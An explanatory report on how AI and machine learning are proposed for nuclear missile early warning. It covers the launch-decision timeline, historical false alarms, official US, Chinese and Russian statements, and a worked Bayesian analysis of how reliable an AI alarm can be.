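# Military use of AI for early warning, attack prediction and strategic stability

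## What are early warning and strategic stability?

Early warning means detecting that an attack has begun, or is becoming likely, soon enough to act. Nuclear-armed states depend on it heavily because a ballistic missile takes only about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes less. Governments and defence analysts now propose using artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out missile launches in sensor data, forecast attacks from intelligence reports, spot intrusions in computer networks, and help leaders choose a response. In these proposals, "AI" can mean automated signal processing of a kind engineers first built in the 1950s, machine learning, or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These fail in different ways, so a claim about "AI" in early warning means little unless the speaker specifies the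 technology.

Even a tool that works as advertised might not make nuclear war less likely, because the risk depends on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons. A government that trusts its warning system may feel less need to act early in a crisis, but acting on a false warning could start a war. The United States has published far more about its warning system than Russia or China has, so outsiders know the American system best.

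### Warning, detection and prediction

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, such as the detection of a missile launch, and it comes mostly from sensors. Strategic warning is notice, days to years ahead, that an attack or crisis is becoming likely, and it comes mostly from intelligence. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, gives the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear-armed mobile launchers out of garrison.

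Official usage does not always separate these two timescales. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving "minutes, hours, days, or longer" beforehand. Newer procedures may have replaced it, but an official who promises better "strategic warning" may mean either timescale.

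The instruction also separates detection from discrimination. Detection means identifying an event, such as a launch, against background noise like the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens anyone the system protects. Interpretation goes further, to working out what the other side is doing and why. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a case that shows the difference. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the projected path of one of them looked threatening. Noticing the launches was detection, while recognising them as an exercise was interpretation. Prediction would have meant saying in February that the launches would come in March, which no infrared satellite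 can do because there is no heat to detect before a launch.

### Who and what the system consists of

Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn and direct its nuclear forces. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, fixed and airborne command posts, undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines. The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces, and keeping them ready.

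Designers must ensure that the military can always carry out a presidential launch order, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and that it never fires a weapon by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because making a launch easier to carry out in the worst conditions can also make a mistaken launch easier.

Three command centres matter most for missile warning. NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, assesses attacks on North America. STRATCOM, in Nebraska, prepares the response options. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon monitors the forces and sends out the President's orders.

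### From launch to presidential decision

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the sequence for a large Russian missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The times below are his estimates as an outside expert, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to the command centres |
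| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the President and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 17–20 | The President gives an order and proves his or her identity with codes; the Pentagon transmits it |
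| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

Satellites detect a launch first because a burning rocket motor is visible from space within about a minute. Computers compare its infrared signature with those of missiles observed in the past. Hart and Goldwater explain that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. A detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also respond to many other events.

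Radar can check an infrared warning because it tracks solid objects and does not depend on heat, so a glint that confuses an infrared sensor should not appear on radar. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology, and American procedures require it before officers treat a signal as a viable threat to the United States. In Blair's timeline, though, the radars report only after the President's briefing has started, so for a few minutes the President and advisers may be discussing a threat that only one kind of sensor has detected.

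People assess the data in conferences of rising seniority. In 1980 the lowest level was the missile display conference, among duty officers. Above it came the threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then the missile attack conference, which included the President. Hart and Goldwater give counts for the eighteen months to the end of June 1980:

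- 3,703 routine display conferences
- 147 display conferences about a possible threat to North America, or roughly one every four days
- 4 threat assessment conferences
- no missile attack conference, then or at any earlier time

Almost all warnings went no further than the lowest level of conference. The names of the conferences have since changed, and Hayes found no comparable public figures for today.

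The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference in which the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the STRATCOM commander advise the President, who is at the top of the chain. Only the President can order a launch, and the military must then carry out the order.

Estimates of the President's thinking time vary. Blair's sequence leaves about seven minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Chambers and colleagues object to the picture of a conveyor belt running from alarm to launch: a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, and in most situations would have good reason to. (Whether AI would lengthen or shorten this interval is disputed.)

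The half-hour warning time applies to long-range land-based missiles. Submarine-launched missiles could hit radars and command posts much sooner, and Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to escape detection. Short-range missiles reach troops overseas so quickly that commanders there have chosen what the STRATCOM instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. The same infrared satellites serve both the overseas and nuclear missions.

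### The vocabulary of stability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. American missile submarines on patrol are the standard example. Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that no adversary could credibly threaten these submarines, so an attacker that destroyed every American missile silo would still face retaliation.

Silos, however, cannot be moved out of the way of an attack. This vulnerability gave rise to launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. An American president who launched land-based missiles at minute 17 of Blair's timeline would be launching on warning. US officials usually call this "launch under attack". Successive administrations have kept the option while saying that they do not rely on it.

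Strategic stability exists, for example, between two rivals whose submarines are both well hidden. Neither gains by shooting first or needs a larger arsenal to feel safe. If one learned to track the other's submarines, the second would have reason to build more weapons or keep its existing ones on higher alert.

Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Suppose a long war between Russia and the United States has already turned nuclear on a small scale. If Russian leaders come to believe that a full exchange is inevitable and decide to strike first, crisis stability has failed, even though nobody would have chosen such a strike in peacetime.

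Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's actions make a conflict more severe because they affect the other side in ways that were not intended or foreseen. For example, an enemy might disable one of the shared satellites to protect its short-range missiles in a regional war, and Washington might interpret the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch on warning helps deter a first strike, because an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. Blair disagreed, arguing that building the option into war plans weakened older safeguards, which had required firmer confirmation of an attack. Much of the disagreement is about whether a deliberate attack on the silos or a convincing false alarm is the greater danger.

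### Four false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. In the best-known American case, on 9 November 1979, screens at several command centres showed a simulated Soviet missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without him on board.

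The popular explanation for the false alarm, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says that test software simulating an attack somehow reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. The congressional auditors' report, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), also blames test data that entered the operational system. There is less dispute about what stopped the alarm. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm was dismissed in six minutes. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

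NORAD's computers constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific.

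The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains why officers suspected an error from the start. The boards that displayed the computer's missile counts also displayed the sensor readings, which showed nothing. The command posts were also receiving different numbers, which did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce. The alert still lasted about half an hour, and the fault returned on 6 June after a software fix failed to catch it. Engineers later changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack report.

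Sources disagree about which of these two incidents led to a famous phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recalled that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 incoming missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm that month began at 2:26 a.m., whereas the 1979 alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Also, 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip writing twos over zeros would produce, though 250 is not.

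The Soviet case occurred on 26 September 1983. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty outside Moscow when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles at its highest confidence level. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile in flight. Petrov knew how the system worked and that it could fail, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation would otherwise have been "almost certain", but they offer no evidence, and Petrov had no authority to launch anything.

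On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews saw a track that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the crews had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

The faults involved test software, a communications link, a sensor, and an unread letter. Cross-checking between sensors worked well against the American computer faults because they entered the system after the sensors and did not affect the sensor readings. It would have helped the Russian crews less in 1995, since a real rocket produces both heat and a radar track.

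Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the machine's errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued, in the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have been readier to believe the warning if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Both views can be right, since the record contains only alarms that somebody caught. The number of past incidents alone cannot show how likely a future false alarm is to go uncaught.

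### What machine learning and language models add

These systems were automated before modern AI. In the 1950s, the American SAGE network linked air-defence centres by computer, and NORAD's mountain headquarters has used computers to process warnings since 1966. The Soviet Union went furthest with Perimeter, a system of the 1980s. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the missile silos.

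This older kind of automation follows rules that engineers write. A program might flag any heat source that exceeds a set brightness and moves like a rising missile. When the program makes a mistake, engineers can usually find the rule responsible, though the 1979 failure shows that they cannot always find the cause.

Machine learning replaces some of the hand-written rules with examples. Developers give the software many recordings labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The software can then score new signals. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Similar methods could compare a suspected launch with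 known infrared signatures, or detect when a sensor starts behaving oddly. Such software can pick up patterns too intricate to write out as rules, but its reasons are harder to inspect, and it learns from recorded launches and simulations, never from a real nuclear attack on the United States.

Developers train large language models to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions. The models are poorly suited to reading raw radar returns, but they can condense hundreds of intelligence reports into a page, answer an officer's questions about them, or draft courses of action. They therefore fit the later links of the chain, which are interpretation and decision support (software that summarises information or proposes options for a person who decides). There was room for such tools before language models became widespread. Chambers and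 colleagues found in 2019 that in the most hurried scenarios a president would probably learn of the situation by voice or video conference, and that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool. A language model in that role could leave out a crucial doubt or state something false in fluent prose. Dual phenomenology would not catch the mistake, because the summary could be wrong even if the satellite and the radar were both right.

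## What do governments say AI will do?

Most public claims about AI in early warning come from American officers and officials, in speeches and in testimony to Congress. They describe five functions: detecting an attack, combining data from many sources, predicting an attack, proposing a response, and acting without waiting for a person. STRATCOM's commanders talk most about combining data and helping leaders choose a response, and they reject automatic nuclear launch outright. They rarely specify whether they mean signal processing, machine learning or language models, and they almost never publish test results.

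### Detecting attacks and combining data

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, wrote that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025). He wrote this in a passage on protecting NC3 computer networks from intruders, and the only project he described there was a pilot scheme for network security. Earlier in the testimony, he divided NC3 into three jobs: detecting threats, deciding what to do, and directing the forces. Under detection he listed radars, satellites and intelligence sources, but did not mention AI. He also wrote of a "gap" that engineers must still bridge before nuclear systems can adopt machine learning. Admiral Richard Correll replaced Cotton on 5 December 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses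 Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*).

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on modernising NC3, takes this testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI. That is a fair reading of Cotton's intentions, but the testimony does not show that any missile-warning sensor already relies on machine learning.

Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, gives more detail about detection. Computers filtered cluttered returns from the first American missile-warning radars, and by the 1970s software was separating missile plumes from the background in infrared satellite data. Engineers are now exploring newer methods for telling real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, which caused the Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered scenes.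 Hays gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how much the new methods improve on the old software.

The claims about combining data are broader. In written answers to senators in October 2025, Correll, then STRATCOM's deputy commander, argued that adding "non-traditional sensors" to the warning system would make its warnings more accurate. He did not mention AI in that answer, and some of the gain would come from having more sensors. At an intelligence conference in Florida in August 2026, he said that the United States must fuse space-based sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better, and that AI could help spot patterns leaders had missed, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

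Correll also admitted that the country was "not where we need to be yet", partly because agencies and commands keep intelligence data to themselves. At the same annual conference two years earlier, Cotton (2024), in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, blamed similar trouble on incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to run new systems, and warned that leaders could receive data that was "contradictory or disjointed". Officers who want money for new computers have some reason to emphasize such problems, but two commanders described much the same obstacle two years apart, which suggests that it is real and that progress has been slow.

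The number of systems makes the job harder. *Statement of Lieutenant General Andrew J. Gebara* (Gebara, 2026), Air Force testimony to a House subcommittee, puts the NC3 network at over 150 systems. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, presumably because they divide the same network more finely. Responsibility is also split between Space Command, which now runs the warning sensors and the computer system that merges their data, and STRATCOM, which answers for the integrity of the whole warning system.

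### Predicting an attack

The best-known official claim about prediction comes from US Northern Command, which defends North America. In December 2020 it began a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which military staffs tested software on shared data. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, described the third experiment at a Pentagon briefing on 28 July 2021. He said the software could give days of warning of an adversary's moves, instead of the minutes or hours commanders were used to.

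VanHerck said that most of the data already existed, in feeds from satellites, radars and other sources, but that analysts took too long to get through it. Machine learning could establish what was normal at a site, such as the number of cars in a car park, and alert analysts when something changed. They could then point another sensor at the site for a closer look.

This is a plausible use of machine learning, and it could save significant time. But the "days" are only advance notice that something is happening at a site, and someone must still work out what it means. A full car park or a submarine getting ready to leave port may come before an attack or an exercise, and the software cannot tell which from the change alone. At the briefing, VanHerck gave no figures for how often the software missed a real change or raised a false alarm.

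Correll made a similar claim in August 2026. In GovCIO Media's paraphrase, AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst can spot them, which leaves more time to warn leaders. The article gives no example, lead time or test to support this.

Hays goes further and writes of "predictive intelligence", meaning software that identifies or tracks threats before human operators notice them. His footnote for this idea cites the 2024 speech by Cotton, STRATCOM's commander. In the official transcript, Cotton talks about "actionable insights" and quicker decisions but never claims that AI can foresee an attack.

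### Proposing a response

In the same speech, on 28 October 2024, Cotton said STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". Correll spoke in 2026 of decision-support tools and of war-gaming systems that could model missions quickly. Neither man described a finished product or offered evidence that such tools lead to better decisions.

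According to Hays, an AI tool could trace how a crisis might escalate, simulate how an adversary would react to a particular American move, and suggest options the staff had overlooked. It would work in near real time and draw on both databases and written intelligence. Processing the written intelligence would probably require a language model, though Hays does not specify one.

Hays also reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. AI might still reach them through conventional forces. CJADC2, a large Pentagon programme, aims to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. It is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its tools for threat detection and data sharing directly relevant to nuclear forces. The same infrared satellites already serve conventional and nuclear missions, so software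 that the military adopts for regional missile defence could affect nuclear warning without anyone formally deciding that it should.

The wording of official statements makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether AI is going into NC3. At STRATCOM's symposium in August 2026, Correll said that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time (Salem, 2026, in *STRATCOM*). He listed these as parallel efforts, but a hurried reader could easily take him to mean that the AI was going into NC3.

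### Acting without a person

Cotton repeatedly brought up WOPR, the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In August 2024 he told reporters that visitors to STRATCOM "will not see a WOPR there", according to The Washington Times (2024). That November he added that there never would be one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024). In the October speech, he said that AI would improve decision-making "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

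Original transcripts matter because press coverage can change a speaker's meaning. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported that Cotton, in that speech, wanted a human in the loop because this would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities". In the transcript, those words begin a new sentence about the need to organise STRATCOM around data. The article therefore presents human control as a way to adopt AI faster, although Cotton had presented it as a limit on AI.

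Automatic action short of launching weapons gets less attention. Hays suggests that software could detect jamming or a cyber attack on the communications network and reroute messages faster than any operator. He also warns that the new route might accidentally bypass an important decision-maker, which would change who takes part in a nuclear decision.

### Pressure for speed and calls for caution

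The Pentagon's political leaders have pushed for faster adoption of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a department-wide AI strategy on 9 January 2026. One of its seven lead projects would use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. None of the seven is for missile warning. Hegseth argued in the strategy that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. The strategy sets goals and deadlines but includes no test results to support that judgement.

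That month Hegseth also told SpaceX employees that he would reject any AI model "that won't allow you to fight wars", as AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems reliable and controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons.

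Some senior officers sound warier. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. AP contrasted his remarks with Hegseth's, but the two men disagree less than the headline suggests. Bradley could imagine AI determining which targets to hit if people had good reason to trust it to deliver violence only where they intended. He was talking about strikes, so his remarks are little evidence of what he would accept in a warning system.

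Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2019, while he held that job and strongly advocated military AI, he named nuclear command and control as the one area where he hesitated. In September 2025, in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he predicted that AI would probably enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems over the next decade and do more to support nuclear decisions. He was not endorsing this change, but his forecast may deserve particular weight because he knows how the Pentagon adopts software.

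STRATCOM's commanders have also raised doubts. Cotton called in 2024 for research into the cascading effects of AI models, their unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Correll warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. But he also argued in that speech that the first nation to fully harness AI for sensing, planning and command will have a profound advantage.

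### China's statements and America's description

The Chinese government has said little in its official texts about AI in nuclear warning. In its 2015 white paper on military strategy, it promised to improve its nuclear forces' early warning, command and control, and speed of reaction. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare, the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI, as on the horizon. Neither paper claims that AI will detect or predict a nuclear attack. The government also maintains that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

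In April 2026 Gebara told Congress of a Chinese "policy shift toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". The two terms mean much the same thing. Gebara cited no Chinese document for the shift. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. These times are close to the American ones in Blair's reconstruction.

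Some facts fit the American description. In 2025, Cotton counted 320 new silos in western China and expected the military to keep many of its additional warheads at higher readiness. Silos give China the same motive to launch early as the United States, but a motive is weaker evidence than an order or a doctrine. Launch on warning also does not require AI, since the United States developed it decades ago using infrared satellites and conventional signal processing.

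Gebara said the new posture was coming about despite China's pledge of no first use. In principle the two are compatible, because a country that launches on a correct warning is retaliating. But a country that launches on a false alarm has struck first, whatever its policy. A Chinese shift to launch on warning would therefore make the accuracy of Chinese sensors, and of any software that interprets their data, matter far more to other countries than it did when China planned to wait for warheads to land.

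### Russia, the United Kingdom and NATO

The Russian government has published even less. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows the use of nuclear weapons if Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading toward it, so warning matters as much in Russian policy as in American policy. The doctrine does not mention AI, and the government has not said publicly whether or how its warning satellites and radars use machine learning. Perimeter shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate a good deal, but it dates from the 1980s and is not evidence of what software Russia uses now.

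In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the British government promised that people would keep political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The wording allows for such use but doesn't confirm it. For conventional forces, the government's 2025 defence review set out plans for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, data-analysis software from the American company Palantir, for its military headquarters. It said the software's uses would include merging intelligence, choosing targets, planning, and speeding up decisions. These claims are about conventional operations, and the announcement included no performance figures. Almost nothing is public about whether NATO's nuclear planners use AI.

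### What the promise of human control leaves open

Cotton promised Congress that a person would stay involved in every critical step of "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends American policy on human control beyond the order to fire, to warnings and briefings. Cotton did not say which steps count as critical or what the person has to do at each one. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024, which covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

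Suppose that software scores every heat source the satellites detect and passes on those above a threshold. A second program ranks these by urgency, and a language model summarizes the accompanying intelligence in one page. An officer approves the page, an adviser reads it to the President, and the President decides. None of them has seen the events that scored below the threshold or the doubts that the summary left out, even though there is a person at every later step and the promise therefore seems to hold.

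Duty officers met about seven times a day in 1980 to look at routine sensor events, according to the conference counts. Software that screened out most of these events would spare the officers a lot of tedious work. It would also determine which events they never discussed, and might leave them with less practice at recognising harmless ones.

Software already edits intelligence in ordinary military operations. AP reported that an Air Force general had told Congress about software "bots" that turned top-secret intelligence into a less classified version within seconds for drone operators during the Iran war. The operators could receive material they would otherwise have waited for, but software selected what to remove, at a speed that leaves little time for a person to compare the two versions.

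Hays rates possible uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by how much harm they could do. The ratings are his own judgement, and he calls them illustrative.

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Launching weapons without human approval; assessing threats automatically with models nobody can inspect; treating AI advice as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Sorting and ranking information in command centres; rerouting communications; helping to choose targets |
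| Low | Checking sensors and links for faults; scheduling maintenance; playing the adversary in training |

Official promises address the first item in the high-risk row. Cotton and Correll say they want tools for faster analysis and decision support. These mostly belong in the medium row, where Hays worries that automated sorting could change how leaders see a conflict and bias their decisions. The same tools could become high-risk without any change to the software. A tool that ranks threats is helpful when officers have an hour to question it, but in Blair's timeline the President has about seven minutes, and the advisers may have no other information.

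## How reliable can an AI alarm for a missile attack be?

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the system's error rates and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Nuclear attacks are so rare that a system with very low error rates could still be wrong almost every time it reported one. An alarm is far more likely to be real if a second kind of sensor confirms it, but only if the two sensors rarely make the same mistake. Some proposed uses of AI (here mostly machine learning) would make shared mistakes more likely.

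### How software separates launches from other heat

Infrared satellites image the Earth repeatedly, and software looks for spots that are hotter than their surroundings. It links the spots in successive images into a "track", the apparent path of a moving object. Many tracks come from reflected sunlight or other harmless sources. Machine learning can help sort them, using past tracks that people have labelled real or false.

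The best-documented project of this kind belongs to the US Space Force. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force news release, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. "Real" evidently means an actual launch somewhere in the world, such as a test, not an attack on the United States. But these figures imply only about five real events a month, which looks low for a year with missile wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so the term may have a narrower meaning here.

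The new software assesses dozens of features of each track. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the developers found that it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. This evidence is much firmer than that behind most official claims about AI. The software would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one.

The release does not give the number of real launches in the study. If their share matched daily operations, there were only about 80. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after *n* trials without a failure could still be as high as 3/*n*, so software that detected all 80 launches could miss nearly 4% of launches in the long run.

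In January 2024, while Northrop Grumman was building the software, one of its managers, John Stengel, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the software would still show operators a doubtful track, with a note that it did not look like a real missile. In its release, however, the Space Force talks of reducing the number of false events that operators see. The difference matters because an officer can catch the software's mistake about a real missile only if the track is still on the screen.

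The Space Force planned to accept the software by early 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. In September 2025, Space Operations Command announced that it had accepted new data-processing software for its missile-warning satellites, which it said improved speed and accuracy. That software does not necessarily use machine learning.

### Classifying objects and combining sensors

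Once software has a track that looks real, it can try to identify the type of missile. Computers already compare infrared signatures with those of known missiles. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026, suggests that AI could strengthen this check.

Engineers could also combine satellite and radar data, a process known as fusion. Cortino and Murphy list early-warning radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. Software could match a heat source over Siberia to a radar track over the Arctic, confirm that both belonged to the same missile, and show an operator a single alert with a confidence score.

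*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". It admits that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart.

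The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight to other machines. Peck reports that results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, but that contractors need only demonstrate "significant" improvements in accuracy over existing systems. The request covers space and missile threats in general, and the article does not connect it to nuclear warning specifically.

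| Use of machine learning | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting real tracks from false ones | Proof of concept on 100,000 tracks | In development in 2024; entry into service unconfirmed |
| Matching a launch to known missiles | Outside analysts' suggestions | Proposal |
| Fusing sensors into one scored alert | Pentagon request of September 2026 | Sought from industry |
| Spotting faulty sensors | Outside analysts' suggestions | Proposal |

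Secret programmes may be more advanced. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

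The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the base rate, which is how often an attack is under way, whether or not there is an alarm. P(alarm | attack) is the hit rate, and P(alarm | no attack) is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that a system makes 10 million separate checks and that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000. The system has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. There are 100 attacks, and it catches 99 of them. But it also raises about 10,000 false alarms during the other checks, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The formula gives the same answer:

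0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The table shows how the answer changes with a second sensor that has the same error rates, or with a higher base rate.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor; an attack in 1 of 100,000 checks | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree; same base rate | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |
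| Two sensors agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| One sensor; an attack in 1 of 100 checks | 99,000 | 9,900 | about 91% |

These numbers are invented, and no government publishes the real ones. The base rate is the hardest to estimate because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study of warning systems, cautions that the evidence for such probabilities may be too thin to give more than "fuzzy" figures. If attacks were ten times rarer than in the example, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors would have only about a 50% chance of being real.

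A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the single sensor in the example as 99.9% accurate. A broken sensor that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.999%. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a system that correctly reports "no attack" day after day can convince its operators that it is more accurate than it is.

Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. Engineers often train a model on roughly equal numbers of real and false examples, because it learns little if nearly all of them are false. If such a model gives a track a score of 99%, that score is right when half of all tracks are real, but when only 1 in 100,000 is real, the chance that this track is real is about 0.1%. Engineers have to choose a base rate to correct for this, and an officer who sees only "99%" cannot tell which one they chose.

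An AI warning system needs a threshold score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Waiting for more data usually improves the judgement but leaves less time to respond. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), treat this as a decision that analysts revisit as each new signal arrives. The analysts weigh the risk of a false alert against that of a missed one and allow for the time needed to respond.

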